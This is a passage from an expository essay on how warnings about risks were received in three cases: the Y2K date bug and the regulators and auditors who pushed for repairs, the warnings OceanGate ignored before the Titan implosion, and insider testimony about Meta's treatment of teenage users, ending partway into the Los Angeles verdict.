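Programs that compared dates had the same problem. In 1999, a credit card with the expiry year 00 looked 99 years out of date, so some errors appeared before 2000. Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* reports that in 1992 a kindergarten in Winona, Minnesota, invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to enrol with children born in '88.

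Programmers had good reasons for dropping the digits. In the 1960s computer storage was very expensive, and data was often stored on punched cards with only 80 columns. Leaving out the "19" freed two columns for every date. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2000, had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he saved. He reportedly told Congress in 1998 that "it never entered our minds that those programs would have lasted" more than a few years. But companies kept modifying old programs instead of replacing them, and new programs had to exchange data with the old ones, so two-digit years remained in use after the need to save space had passed.

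### Why de Jager succeeded where Bemer had failed

Bemer had given programmers a way to avoid the problem. He created COBOL's picture clause, which states how much room a data item takes up. "PIC 99" gives a year two digits and "PIC 9999" gives it four. Bemer later said that if programmers had written the four-digit version, nobody would have had to worry.

According to a timeline in Time magazine, he and 47 other computer scientists lobbied for four-digit years from 1960. IBM kept two digits in its successful System/360 computers. In 1967 the US National Bureau of Standards also kept two digits, under pressure from the Pentagon.

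Bemer's 1971 article, "What's the Date?", appeared in the Honeywell Computer Journal, and his 1979 article appeared in a magazine with a wider circulation, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*. His tone was mild. "Don't drop the first two digits," he wrote in 1979. "The program may well fail from ambiguity." He retired in 1982. Time's *The History And The Hype*, published a year before the deadline, reports that he met only derision.

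In 1977, in his first job at IBM, de Jager noticed that a banking computer asked for the year as two digits, and he told his manager it would not work in 2000. The manager laughed and pointed out that de Jager would be 45 by then. For the next 13 years, de Jager joked about the problem like everyone else.

A more senior insider fared worse. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, describes a warning given at the British bank where he worked on security. In 1986 the bank was about to spend four years rebuilding its accounts on an American software package. Anderson's boss, the computer security manager, saw that the package used two-digit dates and warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The bank would therefore have at most four years' use of the new system before it had to start removing it. His superiors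 replied angrily that the board had approved the plan and that nobody could oppose it. He resigned in February 1987, and the bank later spent a fortune on the problem he had described.

De Jager's "Doomsday 2000", published in the trade newspaper Computerworld in September 1993, compared the industry to a driver about to hit the car in front. By 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year and running a website about the problem. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997), he asked readers to imagine every computer program in the world going on strike on the same day.

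The louder tone probably helped, but the approach of 2000 seems to have mattered more. De Jager had presented the same facts in 1977 and persuaded no one. Managers could then reasonably say that their systems would be scrapped long before 2000, but that argument was no longer reasonable by the mid-1990s.

The nearer date also changed managers' incentives. In the 1970s, a manager who paid for a repair would have been spending money on a successor's problem. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005), an Australian economist's attack on the whole effort, describes how a manager who proposed waiting in the late 1990s would get little credit if nothing happened and plenty of blame if something did. A manager who repaired everything could not lose, because he could attribute a quiet New Year to his own work. Fear of lawsuits increased this imbalance, particularly in the United States.

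De Jager's audience was also better placed to act than Bemer's readers, though he and others had not yet reached the people who controlled budgets. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70% of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Organisations could also test the warning on their own machines. In 1993, staff at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, set their clocks forward to 1 January 2000, and the missile alert system crashed. In 1997, Chrysler shut down a Michigan assembly plant to run the same test. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate pay stopped working. DuPont's managers had no similarly quick way to test the effects of drinking PFOA for 30 years.

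It is unclear how much of this de Jager caused. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs by December 1996 after seven years' work, so it must have started around 1989, before his article. IBM acknowledged the problem publicly in 1995. He probably led firms that had not yet started to begin sooner, and each extra year helped because the deadline could not move.

### Regulators, auditors and customers

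Only the owner of a program could authorise its repair. Much of the work therefore depended on outsiders who could make directors pay attention.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, issued staff guidance on the year 2000 problem in October 1997. It issued formal instructions in August 1998, in its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998). A company had to report on the problem if it had not finished assessing it, or if the consequences would be material. Managers had to judge those consequences as if they were making no repairs, so few companies were exempt. Each report had to describe the company's readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, also wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies.

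Only 10% of the annual reports that companies filed in early 1997 contained the words "Year 2000". After the SEC's staff revised their guidance in January 1998, 70% did. This was an increase in disclosure, which is easier to measure than work on the problem. The staff read the filings of 1,023 companies and thought many had too little detail to be much use to investors.

Bank supervisors could go further because they already had the right to inspect. Examiners checked each bank's progress against a series of deadlines, and the agencies rated it satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory, according to the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. On 15 October 1998 the regulators turned their advice into requirements, with civil penalties for banks that failed to produce or carry out an acceptable plan, as the legal publisher Mondaq (1999) noted. Mondaq's *Year 2000 Bank Examinations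 The Regulators Have Arrived* reports that two months later the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order against the Zia New Mexico Bank in Tucumcari. By August 1999 the FFIEC (1999), the regulators' joint council, reported that only a few institutions were lagging.

Auditors put pressure on companies that no regulator inspected. Thomas says that by 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that, without proof that critical systems would work, the auditors could not sign accounts that assumed the business would continue. He thinks it takes changes in auditing and regulation to get a board to act.

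Customers in turn put pressure on suppliers. In January 1997, the British Standards Institution published four short rules for handling dates, and companies wrote them into contracts. Visa first asked its member banks not to issue cards expiring in 00, because about a tenth of card machines rejected them. It later prepared monthly fines for banks whose systems still failed.

Much of the correspondence between firms was useless. Anderson, by then at Cambridge University, found that lawyers had drafted suppliers' letters so carefully that the letters guaranteed nothing. Britain's hospitals each had to write to the same equipment makers, because the government's Medical Devices Agency had decided in 1997 that it would be irresponsible to run a central list.

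The lawyers were cautious because companies might be sued if what they said about their readiness proved wrong. Companies told the Senate that they would not share what they knew for this reason. DuPont had tried to keep its knowledge of PFOA off paper partly out of a similar fear. This time Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith. Plaintiffs generally could not use a company's own readiness disclosure against it to prove that the contents were true, though FindLaw's *Year 2000* stresses that the law did not require anyone to disclose anything. A second law, in July 1999, aimed to discourage frivolous lawsuits over failures.

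The British government relied more on persuasion. It helped set up Taskforce 2000 in 1996 to raise awareness in private firms. The Labour government elected in 1997 added its own agency, Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. In 1998 it also set aside £70 million to help smaller businesses. Anderson, who advised officials, thought the effort was badly run. Responsibility passed from one minister to another, and his sources said the Treasury refused to believe the problem was real.

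On the four-step scale, the industry acknowledged the risk by about 1995 and mostly changed its conduct between 1996 and 1999. American banks came under a binding rule in 1998. No law required firms in lightly regulated industries to make repairs, but they did so because auditors, customers and lawyers had made it risky not to.

### The repairs and their cost

The thorough repair expanded every year to four digits in the programs and the stored data. This was slow and expensive, because every connected system had to change too. Many firms chose a cheaper method called windowing, which kept two digits but added a rule for guessing the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The person born in 1965 would then be 2000 − 1965 = 35, which is correct, but the program would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015. The window also expires, and Thomas notes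 that nobody knows how many systems still depend on one. Other firms replaced their old systems altogether, which suppliers and consultants often recommended because it earned them more.

Nobody properly counted the money spent on the bug. The table gives the main estimates from Quiggin, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations.

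| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | American government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private sector worldwide | $200 billion |
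| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |
| Australian government | Australia | A$12 billion |

The estimates differ partly because firms used the occasion to buy equipment they would have bought anyway. The Commerce Department said that some of the spending brought forward later investment. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300–500 billion but concedes that the evidence for it is poor.

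In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as skilled programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. So the organisations that followed the warnings first paid much more per line than those that ignored them until 1999.

### What went wrong, before and after midnight

Engineers found serious faults in time to fix them. Thomas reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired, and that a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operators moved its clocks forward. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering. Such tests are the best evidence that the danger was real, because the people responsible for the systems saw them fail. But people who had worked on the repairs chose which tests to publicise, and a test cannot show how long a company would have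 needed to recover.

Fears about microchips inside ordinary equipment turned out to be greatly exaggerated. In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. The Senate committee found that by the last quarter of that year, testing pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%. By then firms had already paid to check lifts, fax machines and production lines.

When the date arrived, most failures were trivial. A customer in New York State was charged $91,250 for renting a video for 100 years. Hundreds of slot machines stopped in Delaware. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process some satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas lists reports of 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, although the Senate committee recorded only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants.

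The most harmful failure Thomas describes took longer to surface. In January 2000, a laboratory computer system used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, through much the same error as in the sum at the start of this section. More than 150 women received the wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, which depends on the mother's age, and women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition.

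### Was the work necessary?

Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have protected the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and repaired the others only if they broke, as they do with most software faults. Italy is his best example. Its official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany. Nothing serious happened in either country. Millions of small American firms also had not prepared, and they reported few problems.

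He also thinks the evidence was available in advance. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as companies began handling dates in 2000, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. A weakness of this argument is that companies had been repairing the critical systems first.

An aluminium plant in Western Australia shut down on the last day of 1996 because its control software could not handle day 366, and the stoppage damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown and overrode the fault by hand. The incident counts against Quiggin's argument that faulty dates could not matter much because leap years before 2000 had caused no publicised trouble.

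Anderson reached a similar conclusion to Quiggin's by inspecting equipment at Cambridge University. Its departments and colleges included clinics, laboratories, kitchens and an aerial photography unit, so he regarded them as a fair sample of small and medium-sized organisations. On 11 December 1999, before the outcome was known, he reported that none of the faults found there would have done serious harm if the university had ignored it until January. In 1996 the bug had been one of his reasons for buying a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, and in July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%.

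Defenders of the work offer three main replies. One is that people who did little benefited from other people's repairs. Italy and Cambridge used much the same software and equipment as everyone else, and the makers had already corrected a lot of it for their most demanding customers. Anderson's own survey supports this reply, since manufacturers supplied fixes for all of the university's expensive equipment that needed one, such as its scanners. His finding is therefore good evidence that most customers had little to do, but not of what would have happened if the manufacturers had done nothing.

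Quiggin answers that if piggybacking worked so well, Australia should have done it too. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have waited for another to go first.

Late repair is another explanation. Countries that started in 1999 had cheap tools and knew where to look, and the Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much these countries did in the final two months. Many turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the fault without removing it.

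The International Y2K Cooperation Center adds that countries spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers. Using telephone lines as a rough measure of dependence, it found that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 per line and Italy $97. Italy's spending was therefore substantial, at about half the American rate. But these figures cover only one year, and International Data Corporation put total American spending at about four times its 1999 figure, so the full gap was probably much wider. Differences in dependence don't refute Quiggin's argument either, because Italy was a rich country with many computers.

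The record of failures abroad is also incomplete. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, though reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said people had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee's own list, which it could not verify, includes faults at more than 15% of France's small businesses and a court in Bari, Italy, that erased its 1999 data. Still, nobody could have hidden a failure as large as a national power cut. These reports suggest that the unprepared had more trouble than newspapers noticed, but not that they suffered a disaster.

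Much of the disagreement comes down to how long a failed system would take to repair. A shop can correct a bill in minutes, and a university can fit a metal lock when an electronic door stops working. Anderson knew from his time in banking that changing a large, heavily modified accounting system could take years, so waiting for one to fail would have been reckless. The experience of Italy and small firms is weak evidence about such systems, because they either repaired their critical systems or had none of comparable size. It does suggest that much of the checking elsewhere was unnecessary.

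Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin agreed in *Y2K* that the repairs were important and successful for large organisations whose essential systems relied on correct dates. He objected to the precautions recommended to everyone else. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, and the advice there included checking the microwave ovens. One of the programmers who replied to him had worked on software for medical laboratories and remembered finding faults that could have affected millions of patients.

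A proper study done while the records still existed might have separated the useful repairs from the wasted ones. The Australian government reported on its programme in 17 pages without trying to weigh costs against benefits. The American and international bodies that had led the work wrote their own reviews and disbanded within about two months of the date change.

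## The Titan submersible: an engineer and an industry committee are ignored

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, the company in Everett, Washington, that had built the vessel. Rush had received two warnings about Titan early in 2018, one from his own director of marine operations and one from specialists across the submersible industry. Nobody who warned him could force OceanGate to act, as auditors and bank examiners could force reluctant companies to act during the year 2000 repairs.

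### Classification and why Titan had none

A classification society is a private body, such as the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) or the European group DNV, that writes technical rules for ships and checks whether vessels meet them. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) on the disaster, ABS engineers review a submersible's design, certify its materials, check its construction and testing, and return for regular surveys. Will Kohnen, who chaired a committee on crewed submersibles at the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, told Marine Technology News that about ten vessels in the world could dive to the depth of the Titanic, nearly 4,000 metres, and that of them only Titan lacked certification.

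Titan would have struggled to get classification. Its passengers sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends, and no classification society had ever accepted carbon fibre for a crewed hull that must resist outside pressure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a procedure for approving new materials, but it is demanding. Among other tests, three full-scale hulls must withstand six times the maximum working pressure. Another hull must go through repeated cycles of pressure, and the number of dives allowed is half the number of cycles, minus 1,000, so a builder who wanted 100 dives would need 2,200 cycles. An independent body must witness the tests.

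In a February 2019 blog post, "Why Isn't TITAN Classed?", OceanGate gave its reasons for declining classification. It argued that most accidents come from human error, which classification does not address. It also said that approval often took years and that explaining each new idea to outsiders was "anathema" to rapid innovation. The first point is true, but it is a reason to have good operating procedures as well as classification. OceanGate's procedures were poor. Its safety manual required staff to cancel a dive after three serious problems, but investigators found no dive that had been cancelled for that reason.

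Patrick Lahey, whose company builds certified submersibles, disputed the point about innovation before Congress. *Statement of Patrick Lahey* (Lahey, 2023) describes how DNV's engineers helped his firm develop a novel craft for the deepest parts of the ocean. Its hull was titanium, which classification societies already accepted, so the example doesn't show that they would have approved carbon fibre. But OceanGate would have learned something about its hull even from a refusal.

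Classification was voluntary, but American law requires a Coast Guard inspection certificate for a submersible carrying even one paying passenger, and Coast Guard policy limits inspected submersibles to a depth of 150 feet. For its earlier submersibles, OceanGate had relied on the lighter rules for research vessels and called its customers "citizen scientists", then "mission specialists". Some Coast Guard districts accepted this and others objected. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist told Rush that taking paying passengers to the Titanic would be illegal. By the reservist's account, Rush replied that he would register Titan in the Bahamas and work in international waters, and that he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

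### Lochridge's inspection

David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot from Scotland, had been responsible for the safety of OceanGate's crew and clients since 2016. He inspected Titan in January 2018, as the engineers prepared to hand it over to his department. His report, OceanGate (2018), lists missing bolts, a battery held down by ratchet straps, and flooring that kept burning and giving off toxic fumes after he removed the flame.

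His main concern was the hull. He could not examine its surface because the engineers had already coated it, but he had seen voids and delamination (separated layers of carbon fibre) in the ends that the manufacturer had cut off. He warned that repeated dives could fatigue the bonds between layers, especially in a hull with such flaws. He asked for non-destructive testing, which looks for hidden defects without damaging the material, before anyone dived in Titan. He also recommended uncrewed pressure tests.

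The director of engineering had refused to give Lochridge the test records for the window. Lochridge later wrote in emails to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, that the manufacturer had certified the window only to 1,000 metres, a quarter of the intended depth (OSHA, 2018).

Rush and other senior managers met Lochridge the day after he submitted the report. Rush, who recorded the two-hour meeting, said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety but that his views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate dismissed him within days, citing an "impasse" over the hull.

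Rush apparently believed what he said about Titan's safety. In the same meeting he called the dives among the safest things he would ever do, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, and that December he dived alone to 3,939 metres. DuPont's managers had weighed the cost of cutting emissions against a risk to their neighbours, but Rush was also risking his own life, and he still did not listen. His willingness to dive probably reassured customers who could not judge the hull themselves.

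### The complaint that did not reach the Coast Guard

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to OSHA under a law that forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. The law let OSHA investigate his dismissal, but the Coast Guard had authority over the vessel. The BBC reports that OSHA told him the case was urgent because it concerned public safety. On 26 February the investigator emailed the complaint to a Coast Guard officer who had handled such cases before. Forensic examiners later established that the officer never received it. In March the investigator assured Lochridge that OSHA had notified the Coast Guard, and Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself.

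That month OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 towards its legal costs. In June it sued him for giving confidential information to OSHA. Draft court papers in the agency's case file, OSHA (2023), also name his wife as a defendant. The OSHA investigator later called the lawsuit "a big red flag", because companies sometimes sue to intimidate people who complain to the government. Many states restrict such suits, but Washington's supreme court had struck down the state's law in 2015, and legislators did not replace it until 2021.

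The investigator had a backlog and never began the inquiry. Lochridge and OceanGate settled their dispute in November 2018, according to ABC13, and he withdrew his complaint in December. He said he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end.

The Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity and thinks early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic plans. Nobody can know whether it would have, but the Coast Guard had clear jurisdiction over the waters in Washington State where Titan was making shallow test dives in February and March 2018. Stopping Titan would have been harder later, when it operated on the high seas.

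### The industry letter

Other submersible specialists were worried too. At a conference in February 2018, some of them discussed what to do about OceanGate, with suggestions ranging from legal action to voicing their concerns. They decided to write to Rush, and Kohnen drafted the letter.

Marine Technology Society (2018), dated 27 March, describes "unanimous concern" that OceanGate's experimental approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic". The specialists accused the company of misleading the public by advertising that Titan would meet or exceed DNV's safety standards when it apparently had no intention of following DNV's rules. They accepted prototype testing as a valid way to prove new technology, but asked that, at a minimum, DNV or ABS review and witness the tests, which they conceded might cost OceanGate time and money.

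Accounts differ on who signed the letter. *OceanGate was warned of potential ‘catastrophic’ problems with Titanic mission*, a New York Times story carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reported more than three dozen signatories, including oceanographers and submersible executives. The Coast Guard says there were more than 20. After the implosion, the Marine Technology Society's officers said in *Message from MTS Leadership* that the committee had never signed or sent the letter and that the society had never approved it. Most likely, many people agreed to sign a draft that the society's board then declined to issue because it considered the letter outside the society's bylaws. A committee member shared the draft with OceanGate anyway.

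Rush read it and telephoned Kohnen to complain, announcing that he was leaving the association. Kohnen replied that Rush could not leave because he had never paid to join, and that he had a responsibility to everyone in the field. The society's officers say the two men "agreed to disagree" on the technical points.

The letter had weaknesses besides its uncertain status. Some of the people behind it ran other submersible companies, and much of the text concerned the industry's reputation, so Rush could dismiss it as established firms protecting themselves. It was also private, so customers who might have asked for their money back did not see it until reporters obtained it in June 2023.

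### The first hull cracks

In April 2019 Karl Stanley, another submersible operator, joined a test dive to 3,760 metres and heard cracks like gunshots coming from one part of the hull. He emailed Rush, urging him to stop diving until he had found the defect and warning against "not listening to the hull yelling at you" (Stanley and Rush, 2019). Rush planned up to five more dives.

OceanGate's director of engineering, Tony Nissen, had more influence than Stanley or Lochridge because Rush wanted his approval. He refused to sign off on that summer's Titanic expedition, which forced Rush to schedule more tests. In late May a pilot found a crack about four feet long on the inside of the hull. OceanGate told its customers the expedition was off because the support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. In July it fired Nissen.

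The hull that Lochridge had inspected therefore never reached the Titanic, and OceanGate built another. This partly vindicates him. His findings about the offcuts did not apply to the new hull, which failed in 2023, but his request for proper testing still did. After tests in a pressure chamber, the company took the new hull on only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it started carrying passengers to the wreck in 2021.

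### What the investigators found

The new hull was probably damaged in July 2022, when layers of carbon fibre separated at the end of dive 80 (OceanGate's count included the scrapped hull's dives). Sensors recorded a change in how the hull deformed under pressure. Rush had promised that this monitoring system would give ample warning of danger, but OceanGate plotted the readings against time. Plotting them against depth would have made the change clear. The company then left Titan outdoors through much of a Newfoundland winter without buying a $1,750 cover, and the next summer it towed the vessel thousands of miles across rough seas. That season it had no director of engineering, the position from which Nissen had blocked the 2019 expedition.

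The Coast Guard traces the implosion, at a depth of about 3,346 metres, to either a glued joint at the front or the carbon fibre near it. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, blames an inadequate engineering process. According to the NTSB finding quoted in Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage*, delamination (separation between the layers) weakened the hull until part of it buckled. Lochridge had warned about delamination five years before the implosion.

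The NTSB concluded that OceanGate was unaware of the damage, according to *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025), but the Coast Guard leaves open whether staff failed to review the readings, misunderstood them or wilfully ignored them. It lists the firm's "toxic workplace environment" among the main causes, because OceanGate used dismissals and threats of dismissal to discourage people from raising concerns. If Rush had survived, the investigators would have recommended referring him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

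### Why nobody stopped it

Several bodies had some say over Titan or over OceanGate's conduct, but each had a limited role.

| Body | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classification societies | Refuse to certify Titan | OceanGate never applied |
| US Coast Guard | Require an inspection certificate | OceanGate never applied, and OSHA's email went astray |
| OSHA | Investigate Lochridge's dismissal | It never started |
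| Bahamas maritime authority | Refuse to register Titan without classification | OceanGate dropped its inquiry and left Titan unregistered |
| International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency | Issue guidelines | They were voluntary |
| OceanGate's board | Challenge Rush | It mostly heard his plans and commented on them |

A classification society or registry can refuse an applicant, but OceanGate could avoid refusal by not applying. Voluntary certification had worked well for operators who wanted it. The specialists could point to an enviable 40-year safety record, and every other vessel that could reach the Titanic was certified. But they relied on persuasion, which did not work on OceanGate, the one operator that rejected the standard.

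Outsiders also had little financial leverage over OceanGate. The biologists who followed the 1974 moratorium depended on colleagues for materials and mostly on the NIH for grants, whereas Rush was OceanGate's main investor and lent it $1.85 million in its last year. Insurers often want a classification certificate, but Lochridge told OSHA that Titan was uninsured. OceanGate spent customers' payments directly on running costs and refused refunds after the 2019 cancellation, so each delay made the next expedition more urgent.

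The rules may also have pushed OceanGate away from regulation. Industry leaders told the investigators that the 150-foot limit discouraged legitimate operators and might tempt others to work outside the law. OceanGate could have sought classification regardless of the limit, so the rules don't excuse it. But the industry leaders' account suggests that the Coast Guard had less influence over deep passenger dives because its rules offered no workable route for them.

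### What has changed since

OceanGate has permanently ceased operations. The clearest change in practice since the lost email is that OSHA now sends seamen's retaliation complaints to a shared Coast Guard inbox that duty staff monitor full time. The Coast Guard also has procedures for tracking the complaints, and the two agencies have trained investigators together.

The larger reforms were still proposals when the Coast Guard reported in August 2025. Its investigators recommended that any submersible with an American builder, owner or operator meet a classification society's standards if it carries anyone besides its owner. They also wanted to end the research-vessel exemption for submersibles and make the international guidelines mandatory. In October the NTSB made four recommendations to the Coast Guard. On the four-step scale, OceanGate never acknowledged to the people who warned it that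 the risk existed. More than two years after the deaths, the binding rule that the 2018 letter's drafters might have wanted was still a recommendation.

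## Social media: Facebook and Instagram staff on harm to users

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay most US states up to $17.1 billion and to limit how long teenagers can use its apps. A week earlier Arturo Béjar, who had worked on user safety at Meta for about eight years, had told a federal jury in California why his efforts there had achieved so little. Unlike the submersible specialists who warned OceanGate, who had no one to turn to with the power to stop it, Meta's critics eventually had state governments and thousands of private plaintiffs on their side. Even so, the main changes came about five years after the best-known warnings.

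### What Béjar saw and what he wanted

Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, mostly on cyberbullying. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team, partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on the app. According to The Next Web's *Meta's first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg's culture*, his second period there ended in 2021 with an internal warning about harm to teenagers.

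NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar had seen several internal studies that asked users, including teenagers, about harmful content they had come across and the negative feelings that went with it. Surveys like these are good evidence of how often people report bad experiences, but weaker evidence that an app makes teenagers ill, because teenagers who are already unhappy may use it more or see more upsetting posts.

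Much of Béjar's complaint was about default settings. Instagram has a Quiet Mode that mutes notifications, but users have to find it and turn it on, and most never do. He compared this to a car whose driver must switch on the airbag before every trip, and said such features were "designed to fail". He also called three standard features "inherently unsafe for teenagers": videos that play automatically, counts of how many people liked a post, and infinite scroll, a feed that never ends.

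Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026) reports Béjar's testimony that design changes happened only if Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, ordered them. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," Béjar said. If that is right, a concern that never reached Zuckerberg was unlikely to get far. But Béjar had dealt with him dozens of times, so a lack of access can't be the whole explanation.

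Meta's lawyer asked Béjar whether he or his teams had solved any of the risks they worked on. He said they had not, and that his colleagues were well qualified. His answer supports Meta's argument that the problems are hard, but it does less to explain Meta's default settings, because a company can turn on a setting it has already built without first solving bullying.

### One feature and two percentages

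In 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, a message suggesting that young users pause after a set time. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes an internal document from the trial showing that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature. Around the time of the launch, Mosseri had written in a blog post that "more than 90%" of those who used it kept it on.

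Both figures can be true. Out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 would have had the feature on at some point, and if nine in ten of them kept it, about 16 would still have had it on. A parent who read the blog post could easily have thought the number was closer to 900. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure and that parents had no way of knowing it at the time.

He also said the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and he wished the company had fixed the feature sooner. In late 2024 Meta turned the feature on by default in its new Teen Accounts, which apply protective settings to teenagers automatically. Mosseri said the early figure was by then "entirely moot". The lawyer for Colorado replied that the states had sued Meta in 2023, a year before the change.

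Mosseri objected to reporters and lawyers "taking small bits from much larger documents". The objection is fair in general and partly applies here, because Take a Break was one of many features and the 1.8% figure measured its use at one moment. But the states used that figure to show what Meta knew when it published a much more flattering one, and the rest of the document would hardly change that.

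The same hearing also covered messages between Instagram employees who were preparing a presentation for Mosseri on the problematic content that teenagers see. The messages refer to advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data he would be shown, because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known about this, and that it made sense for the staff to want the information to be accurate. Going by the messages, fear of lawsuits appears to have kept findings from the head of Instagram. A similar fear had led a DuPont lawyer to teach staff what not to write down about PFOA.

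### From the 2021 leak to the states' lawsuit

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal internal documents that highlighted risks to teenagers' mental health. Zuckerberg responded in a widely shared Facebook post that it was "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety. By Béjar's account, only Zuckerberg could have ordered a change.

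In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reports that, according to Washington's attorney general, court records unsealed that autumn showed Meta had disregarded concerns from experts and its own employees about how notifications and image filters harm teenagers. The lawsuit also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13, who are not supposed to have accounts.

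Béjar testified to a Senate committee on 7 November 2023, after the states had filed their suit, so his testimony can't have prompted it, although he later became important to the case. Haugen's documents had been public for two years and are a likelier influence, but the states also had their own reasons to act and their own powers to demand documents.

### Why Meta was slow to change

Meta makes its money from advertising, so it earns more the longer people scroll. Almost every remedy the insiders favoured would shorten the time that some users spend on the apps. The refrigerant makers could sell a substitute for CFCs at a higher price, but Meta had no comparable product to sell to people who used its apps less. *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) is an Associated Press report on a second day of Béjar's testimony, and according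 to its headline, pay was tied to keeping children online. If so, staff who argued for a limit would have risked lowering their own bonuses.

Zuckerberg answered this criticism by asking a jury in Los Angeles why anyone would keep using a product that gave them a bad time. By that reasoning, a company that wants users to return has every reason to protect them. The argument works for a restaurant, but it fails if the critics are right that some teenagers use the apps compulsively, since those users would come back whether or not they enjoyed it. Most of the dispute is about how many teenagers use the apps compulsively.

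The companies insisted throughout that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, and that young people's troubles have many causes. Meta's own surveys could not settle the matter, because even when teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse, people could still argue about what would have happened without it. Internal warnings based on such evidence are easier to put off than those of DuPont's ozone scientists, who could point to shared measurements of the atmosphere.

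American law gave the companies a further reason to wait. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, they are not legally responsible for what their users post, and for decades this stopped most cases before a jury could hear them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), lawyers got around the law by suing over how the apps were built rather than over what users posted. They treated infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters as product defects. Béjar and other employees had complained about many of the same features, which is presumably why insiders became such useful witnesses once lawyers adopted this approach.

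### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these cases to reach a verdict was a bellwether, a test case that a court tries early so that both sides can judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She developed depression and a distorted view of her body, and used to leave class to check how many likes her posts had.

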